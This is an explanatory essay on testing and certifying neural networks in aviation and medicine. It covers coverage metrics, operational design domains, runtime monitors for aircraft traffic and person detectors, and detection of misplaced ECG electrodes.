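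Pairwise tests would reveal a fault that two values cause together. If the classifier misreads every yellow LED above 50 °C, the test that combines those two values will fail. Any of the 15 pairs in that test could have caused the failure, but the developer can rule out those that also occur in successful tests.

The same plan could easily miss a fault that depends on a combination of three values. Suppose the classifier misreads yellow LEDs above 50 °C only if they are in the oldest age class. The 20 tests include yellow in the hottest band exactly once, so they test it with only one of the four age classes. The six parameters have 946 combinations of three values, and 20 tests can cover at most 400 of them. The same data set therefore covers 100% of the pairs of values but only about 1% of the 1,920 full combinations.

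An LED's age and production batch may interact, for instance if one batch ages faster, and so may heat and cable resistance. A developer can require all three-way combinations of values for such parameters and only pairs for the rest, but making this choice requires knowing the physics.

### Parameters, intervals and the space inside a cell

If all the LEDs came from one batch, the data could contain at most 161 of the 199 pairs, a coverage of 81%. But if the developer deletes the production batch from the list of parameters, only 142 pairs remain, and the same data can cover all of them. This raises the maximum coverage to 100% without making the detector any safer.

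The choice of ranges has a similar effect. The VCAS domain extends to a relative altitude of 1,500 feet in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, 2,800 feet in Stefani and colleagues' study, and 3,000 feet in Christensen and colleagues' study. These differences are acceptable in demonstrations of a method, but a certification authority would have to agree on the range before a coverage percentage would be meaningful.

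Coverage also depends on the width of the intervals. If the DLR team had divided the time into ten-second intervals instead of one-second ones, there would be 19,200 combinations instead of 192,000, and the same data could cover anywhere from 3.36% to 33.6% of them. Wider intervals make full coverage easier to reach, but they leave more untested space around each data point.

The DLR team states that a covered combination shows only that someone tested there, not that the network behaves correctly. Even if the network answers correctly at one point, it may be wrong elsewhere in the same cell. For example, a measurement at 51 °C counts as covering the band from 50 to 60 °C, but the classifier might start to misread yellow LEDs at 57 °C.

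An LED's voltage changes by about 2 millivolts per degree, so a measurement at 55 °C is within about 10 millivolts of what the same LED would show anywhere between 50 and 60 °C. If shifting the measured curve by up to 10 millivolts in either direction doesn't change the classifier's answer, the answer holds across that temperature band for that LED. A developer could require this margin in every cell, in addition to a correct answer.

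## Neuron coverage as a measure of testing

Counting covered combinations cannot reveal a parameter that nobody listed. Code coverage, a form of structural coverage and the usual check on ordinary avionics software, does not depend on such a list. It shows which parts of a program are never run by tests written from the requirements. Since 2017, researchers have tried to apply the same idea to the neurons of a network.

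### What structural coverage finds in ordinary code

Suppose ADIMA's conventional code switches an LED on if the port has passed its check and the host has sent a command. Under DO-178C, how thoroughly the developer must test this line depends on the assurance level. Level D requires no structural coverage. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome on its own.

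| Test | A | B | Correct result | Result if the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true | true | on | on |
| 2 | false | false | off | off |
| 3 | false | true | off | on |
| 4 | true | false | off | on |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough for level B, and the faulty program passes both. For MC/DC, the developer needs tests 1, 3 and 4. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, tests 1 and 4 differ only in B, and the correct result changes within each pair. Either test 3 or test 4 alone would expose the faulty "or".

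Structural coverage can also expose code that should not be there. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a bug that appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. A random 32-bit input has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. Suppose a line left over from a laboratory experiment drives an LED port at 200 milliamperes when it receives this number. No test written from the requirements executes the line, so the coverage report shows it as unexecuted, even if nobody has guessed the number. The developer then has to explain the line and either add a test if a requirement already calls for it, add a requirement if the function is wanted but unspecified, or remove it.

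### Counting neurons instead of lines

Code coverage reveals little about how thoroughly a network has been tested, because processing a single LED curve executes nearly all of the code. Many neurons use an if-statement to output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and one curve usually triggers both outcomes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100% structural coverage of a network.

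Pei and colleagues measured this on 15 networks that classify images, steer cars or detect malware. Ten random inputs executed all the code of every network but activated at most 33.1% of its neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, which for a set of tests T and a set of neurons N is

NC(T) = (number of neurons in N whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / |N|.

(Their printed formula requires the output to exceed t for all tests, but their experiments use "at least one".)

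Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues scaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and measured the coverage of unaltered test images on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

A finer variant comes from Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*. The developer records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, cuts this range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

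KMNC(T) = (number of sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

K-multisection neuron coverage requires tests that produce low, medium and high outputs from each neuron, instead of a single output above a threshold.

### A small LED classifier with full coverage

Here is an invented classifier with one hidden layer, like ADIMA's but much smaller. Its input is the average voltage m of a curve, and its four hidden neurons are

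h₁ = max(0, m − 2.2), h₂ = max(0, 2.2 − m), h₃ = max(0, m − 2.6), h₄ = max(0, 2.6 − m).

The score for red is h₂ − h₁, the score for blue is h₃ − h₄, and the score for yellow is always 0. The network outputs the color with the highest score, which is red below 2.2 volts, blue above 2.6 volts and yellow in between.

| Device | m | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
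| Red LED, 20 °C | 2.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | red |
| Blue LED, 20 °C | 3.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | blue |
| Yellow LED, 20 °C | 2.27 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | yellow |
| Yellow LED, 60 °C | 2.19 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.41 | red (wrong) |
| Motor | 0.50 | 0 | 1.70 | 0 | 2.10 | red (wrong) |

With a threshold of 0, the red and blue LEDs at 20 °C activate all four neurons, so neuron coverage reaches 100% without testing a yellow LED or a higher temperature. If the LED voltage falls by 2 millivolts per degree, the network misclassifies the yellow LED as red above 55 °C. Testing this fault adds nothing to the coverage because the yellow LED then activates the same two neurons as a red LED. The motor also activates these two neurons.

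K-multisection coverage does better if the sections are narrow enough. Suppose the training data range from 2.10 to 3.10 volts. With five sections per neuron, the three LEDs at 20 °C reach 9 of the 20 sections, or 45%, and the warm yellow LED adds none. With ten sections per neuron, they reach 9 of 40, or 22.5%, and the warm yellow LED adds one because its h₄ of 0.41 lies in a section the others missed. But the developer could also reach that section with a red LED at 2.16 volts, which the network identifies correctly. The developer can use the missing section to work out which voltage to try, but the fault depends on which LED produces that voltage.

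Real networks have shown the same weakness. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% neuron coverage, and reports that further errors can remain after that.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Pei and colleagues' program alters an input until similar networks disagree about it, while also trying to activate new neurons. It found thousands of errors. They also ran the search on 2,000 handwritten digits with and without the goal of increasing neuron coverage. In three trials, including the coverage goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%.

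The paper argues that the remaining disagreements are more diverse, and that this matters more than their number. But it measures diversity as the distance between each altered image and its original. A larger distance shows that the program changed the image more, not necessarily that the errors had different causes.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, proposed an explanation for such successes. Much of the evidence for coverage came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. They argued that searches for such inputs find faults because they are designed to, regardless of coverage. Their study was short and preliminary. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), their experiments with natural, unaltered inputs found no correlation between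 a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They used eight networks and three data sets: handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and images from a car's camera. They took two standard methods for creating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They varied the weight of this term to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, then checked whether the sets with higher coverage caused more errors.

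Eight networks, two methods and four thresholds gave 64 possible correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only two were strongly positive (0.76 and 0.75), both from the same method on the same ten-layer digit network, and 33 were negative. The other method gave −0.16 and −0.10 for that network at the same thresholds.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence against neuron coverage than they look. Giving more weight to activating neurons leaves less weight in the search for causing errors, and the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on activating neurons increased. Some of the negative correlation therefore comes from how Harel-Canada and colleagues made the tests. They claim only that raising neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, not that the measure is useless.

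They also found that the search can raise coverage in unhelpful ways. In one trial, they started with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, the network classified 45% of the images as an 8, the digit that tends to activate the most neurons.

Other studies from the period were also discouraging. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks with high coverage were not necessarily harder to fool. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that searches guided by coverage were less effective than searches that aim directly at errors. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed this.

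The evidence is mixed. *NPC* (2022) reports that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage both rose with the number of natural errors in a test set, but not always with the number of adversarial ones. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues against counting errors because many share one cause. For example, a thousand misclassified curves from warm yellow LEDs would count as a thousand errors but reveal one fault. This objection applies to studies that favour neuron coverage as well as those that don't.

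*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still describes neuron activity as a way to determine whether the inputs have covered all possible cases. *NCCR* (2025) argues that blindly raising neuron coverage makes little sense, because the activated neurons depend mostly on the class. In its experiments with three small digit-recognition networks, images of the same digit activated very similar neurons.

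Pei and colleagues had made the same observation eight years earlier and counted it in favour of their measure. In a network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared about 46. Both readings are reasonable. Neuron coverage can show that a whole class is missing from the tests, although it did not in the LED example. It is much less sensitive to the variation within a class that an ODD describes, such as the difference between a yellow LED at 20 °C and at 60 °C.

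### Finer measures and choosing tests

Defenders of structural coverage can reply that most of these failures concern crude measures. Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neural networks, by checking whether switching one neuron on or off can by itself switch a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that measures this and five other criteria, and applies them to networks including TaxiNet, which guides a taxiing aircraft. The LED classifier could never satisfy the adapted MC/DC, because h₁ switches on exactly where h₂ switches off, so no test can change one alone.

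Neural Coverage, proposed in 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, without needing a threshold or sections. For a single neuron, it is the variance of its outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower this measure. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

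The measure's inventors suggested updating the value only when it rises. The result then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still guide a program that generates tests.

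Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped develop a rival approach that measures how surprising an input is compared with the training data. One version compares inputs by the outputs of the network's neurons. It finds the closest training input of the class that the network chose, then divides the distance to that training input by the distance between that training input and the nearest one of another class.

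If the three LEDs at 20 °C are the training data, the warm yellow LED, which the network calls red, is 0.127 from the red LED. The red LED is 0.209 from the yellow one, so the warm LED's surprise is 0.127 divided by 0.209, or 0.61. A second red LED at 2.11 volts has a surprise of only 0.07, and the motor has a surprise of about 11. A developer with 10,000 recorded curves and time to examine 100 could start with the most surprising, and would reach the motor and the warm yellow LED early.

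Such measures are useful for choosing tests, since a poor choice wastes some time but does not support a false claim that testing is complete. This use matters most where checking an answer takes a lot of work, as with photographs that a person has to label. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when developers combine measures that depend on the network's structure with measures that do not. For ADIMA, that would mean selecting surprising curves in addition to covering the domain, although developers can only select from curves that have already been recorded.

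### Behaviour that no requirement asked for

In ordinary software, a developer can go through the lines that no test executed and either connect each one to a requirement or delete it. This does not work for a neuron that no test activated, because the neuron belongs to no particular requirement and deleting it may change the network's answers for every colour. A network can also behave in unwanted ways without having any unused neurons. The classifier mislabels a motor as red using the same weights that it uses for red LEDs, so no part of it is responsible only for that error.

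Boundary coverage, another of Ma and colleagues' criteria, comes closest to a replacement. It checks whether tests have produced neuron outputs outside the range seen in training. In the LED example, it would show that no test had raised h₂ above 0.10. A developer looking for such an input would try lower voltages and find that the network classifies them all as red. But testing a single motor would be enough to meet the criterion for h₂. The criterion would also miss the three silicon diodes whose curve resembles a red LED's, because they keep the neuron outputs within the training range.

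The developer could test the invented classifier on every input. There are 4,001 voltages from 0 to 4 volts in steps of one millivolt, and a printout of the results would show "red" all the way down to zero. A curve with three voltages has about 64 billion combinations, and even a complete printout would not show which of them a real device could produce.

The loss matters most at level A, the level of ADIMA's emergency lighting, because DO-178C requires the most structural coverage there. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially not accept machine learning in applications at levels A and B. In the United States, the FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to approve a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. That network is at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage even for conventional software.

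## Aircraft cameras: domains that parameters cannot fully describe

An LED's voltage depends on four physical quantities, and the collision avoidance networks have at most seven inputs. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, by contrast, consists of 786,432 numbers. A developer can list the weather, the altitude and the position of the sun, but these conditions do not determine the pixels. For example, on two flights at 3,000 feet, at noon and in clear air, one camera may film a red helicopter against a blue sky while the other films a white glider above a snowfield. Both flights are at the same point in the listed domain, but the glider is much harder to detect.

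### The traffic detector of EASA and Daedalean

From July 2020 to May 2021, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a camera system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The report dates from 2021, and the 2024 version adds an appendix. Existing collision avoidance systems rely on compatible equipment in the other aircraft, but a camera can also detect a glider that carries none.

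Conventional software first cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The neural network then draws a box around each aircraft it detects, assigns a category such as "rotorcraft" or "drone", and gives a confidence value. Finally, a tracker, also conventional software, links the boxes from successive images.

The project described the operating conditions mainly as ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
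| --- | --- |
| Time of day | one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset |
| Weather | good enough to fly by sight |
| Height above ground | 300 feet to at least 15,000 feet |
| Pitch of the aircraft | −30 to 30° |
| Roll of the aircraft | −60 to 60° |
| Operating temperature | −15 to 55 °C |
| Minimum detection distance | 10 metres |

Almost everything on this list concerns the aircraft that carries the camera. The list does not limit the colour of the other aircraft, the background behind it or its maximum distance. Distance alone greatly changes how large the other aircraft appears. If 4,290 pixels span a 60° view, an aircraft 10 metres wide is about 41 pixels wide at one kilometre and eight at five kilometres. In one of the project's images, a helicopter covers a single pixel.

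Cima and colleagues consider it impossible to express most aspects of an image as parameters, and they do not claim that a longer list of parameters would solve this.

### From the domain to the data

The images used in development and those from later flights must both come from the distribution that the domain describes. Cima and colleagues propose first checking the listed parameters, such as altitude and time of day. If a data set has the right distribution, each of these parameters must too, and a standard statistical test can detect when one does not. Matching parameters do not guarantee the right distribution, however, because a thousand images could match the expected altitudes and times perfectly and all show aircraft against a blue sky.

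They illustrate the danger with a story they call folklore, about a tank detector that relied entirely on the time of day. A developer can prevent this by requiring images with and without tanks at every time of day. In Daedalean's own example, a network trained on images of the R66 helicopter identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The R66's rotor rests on a part that resembles a cone. This error would have been harder to anticipate, because few developers would list cone-shaped objects as a parameter.

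Cima and colleagues therefore add parameters that software can calculate from the image, such as brightness, contrast and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are). The developer sets a range and a distribution for each parameter and collects images to match. Correcting a bad image afterwards is no substitute for collecting a suitable one, because software can brighten a dark image to the right average but cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record.

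Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, define the operating domain of a ground camera that detects intruding drones. At the system level, the domain includes drones of 0.5 to 1 metre, several kinds of landscape and times from 6 am to 10 pm. For the network, they turn such conditions into limits on the image, including its mean brightness and the drone's size in pixels. They also require drones to appear equally often in every part of the image.

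Their data did not meet this last requirement. About 70% of the objects were in a narrow area around the centre, so the network might have learned to detect drones only there. Belcaid and colleagues cropped and combined existing images to spread the objects out, which more than tripled the data set.

Their check of object sizes is less convincing. The requirement is that 95% of objects cover 20 to 100 square pixels, but they report that almost 95% of the boxes are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 square pixels. The mismatch may only be careless notation. They also divided the data into training, validation and test sets after making the altered copies. Unless all versions of an original image end up in the same set, the test has the same weakness as ADIMA's random split. Cropping can move a drone to the edge of an image, but it cannot add types of drone that are missing from the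 original images.

### Monitors and tracking

Cima and colleagues consider three kinds of monitor for deviations in flight. The first compares conditions such as altitude and time of day with their expected values, and the second does the same for brightness and contrast. The third is a learned check, for example an autoencoder like the one in ADIMA. It can respond to a deviation that nobody listed, but it is hard to describe which of its compressed values are normal, or what has gone wrong when the error is high.

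They ask developers to quantify how often an unfamiliar image would pass all this undetected. That is the right request, but it requires a representative sample of unfamiliar images, which is as hard to obtain as one of all the devices that are not LEDs.

The tracker compensates for the network's brief errors. It treats a new detection as tentative until later images confirm it, which removes many false alarms. If the network misses a confirmed aircraft in a few images, the tracker can extrapolate the aircraft's path.

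How much a tracker helps depends on why the network misses the aircraft. Suppose the network misses 10% of images, and the tracker can bridge four misses in a row but not five. If the misses are independent, the network has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing any given five images in a row. But if half of the missed images come from encounters in which a white aircraft stays in front of snow the whole time, the system never detects the aircraft in about 5% of encounters. Cima and colleagues similarly distinguish errors caused by a tiny quirk of one image, which tend to disappear in the next, from errors in conditions with too little training data, which tend to persist. A tracker is therefore least useful in conditions that the domain description leaves out.

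Their hazard assessment shows what a monitor can gain by announcing a failure:

| Failure of the traffic detector | Advises a pilot | Guides an autonomous aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete loss, announced | minor | minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is a threat |
| Complete loss, unannounced, no threat | major | hazardous |
| Complete loss, unannounced, with a threat | hazardous | catastrophic |

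The grades for the advisory version assume that pilots keep looking out of the window as carefully as they would without the system. This is doubtful when the equipment usually finds traffic before they do. The public version of the report leaves out the fault tree, the assurance levels and the detailed analysis of the tracker because they are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards together would have been enough.

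Avidyne, an American avionics manufacturer, worked with Daedalean to develop this technology into a product called PilotEye. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied in December 2021 for approval to install the system in existing aircraft models. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reported that the system had passed two of four certification audits and that the third was to begin in summer 2025. At that time, nobody had certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation.

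The drone manufacturer Destinus has since bought Daedalean. According to ASDNews' *Destinus completes acquisition of Daedalean* (2025), the planned military uses include interceptors, and civil work is to continue. Evidence collected for daytime flights in light aircraft would not cover an interceptor, even one that used the same network.

### A drone that looks for people

DLR has tested domain monitors in flight. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a drone to represent an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. A neural network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people, and separate software checks whether the conditions suit the network.

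The OD for the aircraft extends from the ground to 100 metres and up to 15 metres per second, in daylight and good weather. The ODD for the network is narrower:

| Condition | Limit | Source of the measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | GPS altitude minus the ground elevation on a map |
| Speed | up to 10 m/s | flight controller |
| Camera angle | within 10° of vertical | tilt of the aircraft |
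| Location | four overlapping areas of one airfield | GPS |

The location limit indirectly controls what appears in the images. Inside the permitted areas the background is fairly uniform, while images taken outside them would also contain trees, streets and cars. The camera angle is also measured indirectly, through the tilt of the aircraft, so the monitor that Torens and colleagues describe would not detect a crookedly mounted camera. No sensor measures the weather or daylight directly.

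Other software calculates each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges. If a flight condition or an image property is outside its limits, a safety switch marks the network's output as untrustworthy. In the planned operation, a warning light then comes on, the automatic landing is disabled and the pilot takes over. The pilot can always see the video, and can see how many images the monitor has rejected in the last 30 seconds. In the tests, the monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so crossing a limit had no effect on the flight.

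The team made twelve flights in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people, and deliberately broke the limits on six of the flights. For example, one flight was at 80 metres and two had the camera tilted by 45°. The team chose 587 of the 6,993 images at random and labelled the mannequins by hand.

| | All flights | Within the ODD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
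| Recall (share of mannequins detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Over all flights, the network found about 349 of 684 mannequins and produced roughly 120 false detections. It did much better within the limits, which is good evidence that the limits as a group exclude difficult conditions. But the team applied all the limits at once, so the comparison does not show which ones matter. It also provides little evidence for exactly where to set them. No flight was planned for a height between 40 and 80 metres, so the upper limit of 50 metres is based on the training data and engineering judgement.

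Even under approved conditions, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues point out that the drone could hover for several seconds and examine up to 15 images of the site per second. But a hovering drone takes nearly the same image each time, so the network may keep missing a person whose clothes blend in with the concrete.

### Two monitors that miss different things

A monitor that checks listed conditions is easy to confuse with one that checks similarity to the training data, because both can reject an image taken under unusual conditions. The first needs a written limit, such as 50 metres, while the second needs a record of the training data and a measure of how far a new image differs from it.

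Torens and colleagues use both on brightness. A fixed limit rejects any image that is too dark, while the similarity monitor rejects brightness values that were rare in training. For several properties together, it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the properties vary together. For two properties that lie x and y standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the distance is

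d = √((x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²)).

Suppose brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.9. A new image is 1.5 standard deviations brighter than average but has 1.5 standard deviations fewer edges. Separate limits of two standard deviations would accept both values, but the image's Mahalanobis distance from the training average is 6.7. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.5.

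The last test flight shows that a monitor of listed conditions can miss blurred images. The team blurred the images by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens, then flew at a height of 40 metres and a speed of 5 metres per second with the camera vertical. Height, speed and angle were all within the ODD. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the number of edges fell sharply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edge score was at most 0.01 for the blurred images and at least 0.1 for all others.

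A limit between those two values would have separated the images perfectly. However, three layers of tape are an easy case, and one layer or a greasy fingerprint might score in between. AOPA reports that PilotEye tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens, but setting a monitor's limit would require knowing how much.

The similarity monitor has the opposite weakness. If the drone climbs from 40 to 80 metres above plain concrete, the brightness, colours and edges of the image may stay much the same, but a person covers a quarter as many pixels. The similarity monitor might then accept an image that the height monitor would reject. Torens and colleagues did not report a test of this case.

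Both monitors could miss a person under a grey umbrella. The height, speed and angle are within their limits, and the averages for the whole image barely change because a person who covers 400 pixels takes up only 0.03% of a 1,280 by 960 image. Cima and colleagues suggest also calculating image properties for small areas, which would help with glare in one corner but not with the umbrella, since that part of the image looks like ordinary concrete.

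### Reading runway signs at level D

Another way to deal with an incomplete domain is to give the network a less important job. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, a study from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, describe a hypothetical system that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. The same network could have three roles:

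| Role | Effect of a detected sign | Assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot's aid | The system reads the sign aloud. | D |
| Safety monitor | The system warns the pilot and, if there is no reaction, brakes. | C |
| Autonomous taxiing | The aircraft uses the sign to steer. | B or A |

For level D, Dmitriev and colleagues had to show that the requirements and training data were consistent and that tests covered each requirement. They did not need structural coverage or detailed software requirements. They tested the network on simulated images and about 50 real images from online videos, and reported that it identified more than 99% of the signs.

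This evidence would be weak for a more critical role. Even 50 independent images without an error would be consistent with a true error rate of 5.8%. When the network did worse than expected on the simulated test images, the team studied the failures, corrected the data and retrained the network until it passed, so those images became part of development. One requirement limits operation to "normal lighting conditions" and clear visibility but gives no numbers for either. At level D this may be acceptable, because the pilot can still read the sign.

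The low level makes gaps in the domain less dangerous, provided that pilots do not come to rely on the voice, but it does not make the domain more complete. A follow-up study, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), aims for level C by adding architectural safeguards and further assurance of the network.

### Can monitoring replace a complete specification?

Some engineers propose using a monitor to compensate for what nobody can prove about a network. Practice F3269, from the standards body ASTM, describes a trusted monitor that checks an untrusted function and switches control to a simpler trusted one if safety is at risk. Cima and colleagues cite an example from the 2017 version in which the untrusted function is a human pilot and the system prevents the aircraft from hitting the ground. This can work because a computer can compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map, and climbing is usually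 a safe response.

The arrangement is harder to apply to a taxiing aircraft that follows a painted centre line. If GPS shows that the aircraft has strayed too far, the monitor can apply the brakes, but an aircraft stopped on an active runway is itself a hazard.

The main problem in monitoring the traffic detector is finding something to measure. The dangerous failure is missing another aircraft, and a monitor could detect this only by finding that aircraft itself. Cima and colleagues argue that such a monitor would be as complex as the network, so the developer would do better to put the effort into the network. They conclude that monitors and fallbacks are not a general substitute for guarantees for the function itself. Even a perfect monitor would only report the detector's failures without making them less frequent.

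This argument is persuasive for complex perception tasks. Torens and colleagues rely on a later version of the ASTM practice, but they still write a specification and use monitoring to enforce it. The software can reject images taken above 50 metres only because somebody decided that height matters and set the limit at 50. EASA's objectives also include both defining the domain and providing a means of monitoring it. A similarity monitor depends less on a list of parameters, but the developer still has to choose what to compare and how much deviation to allow.

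A measurable limit also needs a margin. Two of the test flights were at 20 metres, the lower limit of the ODD. A GPS altitude can easily be a few metres off, so the monitor could alternate between accepting and rejecting the images. A stricter limit would avoid some errors but make the detector unavailable more often.

While the drone is high enough and has power to spare, it can reasonably fall back on hovering, flying to another site or leaving the decision to a pilot. Each option can become unavailable, and Torens and colleagues note that repeated false detections could have the effect of a denial-of-service attack.

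The monitor rejects every image taken below 20 metres, although the aircraft has to pass through this height to land. The network can therefore check that the site is clear before the final descent, but it cannot reliably detect someone who walks onto it afterwards. A pilot watching the video might see that person in time. An air taxi without a pilot would need another sensor for the last 20 metres, or a network trained and tested on images from those heights.

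## Detecting misplaced electrodes in an electrocardiogram

The doctor who reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, usually did not attach the electrodes and cannot see from the printout where they were. An electrode has no identity chip, so software for detecting misplaced electrodes must rely on the voltages alone, as ADIMA does with a bare LED.

*Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* describes a network that identifies implanted devices, such as defibrillators, from images. It names the right group of models 96.4% of the time but cannot identify a model missing from its list. This task is further from ADIMA's because the device is in the patient's body, not plugged into a port. The wearable ECG recorder in *Practical intelligent diagnostic algorithm for wearable 12-lead ECG via self-supervised learning* is a closer match. Before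 a home user uploads a recording, a network checks it for six ways of wearing the device, including one with the left and right arm electrodes reversed.

### Ten electrodes and twelve leads

A standard ECG uses one electrode on each arm and leg and six across the chest, C1 to C6. The recorder combines their voltages into 12 curves, which cardiologists call leads. Krasteva, Jekova and Schmid (2019), in *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG*, set out the calculation. If RA, LA and LL are the voltages at the right arm, left arm and left leg, three of the leads are

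I = LA − RA, II = LL − RA, III = LL − LA.

Three more leads combine the same voltages in other ways. Each chest lead is the voltage at one chest electrode minus the average voltage at the three limb electrodes, so V1 = C1 − (RA + LA + LL)/3. The right leg electrode is the electrical ground and is not in any of the formulas.

In an invented example, the voltages at one instant are −0.5 millivolts at the right arm, 0.1 at the left arm, 0.7 at the left leg and −1.1 at C1. The recorder then shows:

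| Attachment | I | II | III | V1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Arms swapped | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Left arm and left leg swapped | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Right arm and C1 swapped | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Swapping the arm electrodes turns lead I upside down. *Myocardial Infarction Simulated From Improper Telemetry (MISFIT)* describes a man whose ECG suggested a heart attack because of this mistake. A later recording in a cardiologist's office showed no sign of one.

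A swap of the left arm and left leg electrodes is easier to overlook. Leads I and II trade places but both stay upright, and lead III turns negative, as it is in many healthy people. Krasteva and colleagues report that this swap can make the recording look like a heart attack in the heart's lower wall.

Swapping the right arm and C1 electrodes also changes the average that all the chest leads are measured against. Here the average falls from 0.1 to −0.1 millivolts, so V2 to V6 all rise by 0.2 millivolts even though their electrodes stayed in place.

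### Choosing from 3.6 million arrangements

Four limb electrodes allow 24 arrangements and six chest electrodes allow 720. All ten together allow 3,628,800, of which one is correct.

Swapping the two leg electrodes is harmless, so software doesn't need to detect it, and cannot do so reliably from the recording. The legs have nearly the same voltage, so the swap barely changes the recording. *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal* (2025), by Ramadurai, Varadarajan and colleagues, therefore groups the 24 limb arrangements into 12 pairs.

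Studies of neural networks test only a few of the possible wrong arrangements of electrodes. *Detecting and Correcting Electrocardiogram Limb-Lead Electrode Swapping via Deep Learning* (Pandey, Reyna and colleagues, 2026, conference abstract) covers six limb swaps. *A lightweight deep learning approach for detecting electrocardiographic lead misplacement* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers three limb and nine chest swaps. *Lead-wire Interchange Detection with Serial ECGs* (Zhang and Gregg) covers seven limb and 15 chest interchanges, or about 0.0006% of the wrong arrangements.

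That percentage is a poor measure of how good the test is, because people do not make all 3.6 million mistakes equally often. Ramadurai and colleagues examined 1,000 ECGs at a hospital in Chennai, repeated the suspicious ones under supervision and confirmed 15 errors. In eight, someone had swapped the left arm and left leg electrodes, and in three, the two arm electrodes. The other four involved the chest electrodes.

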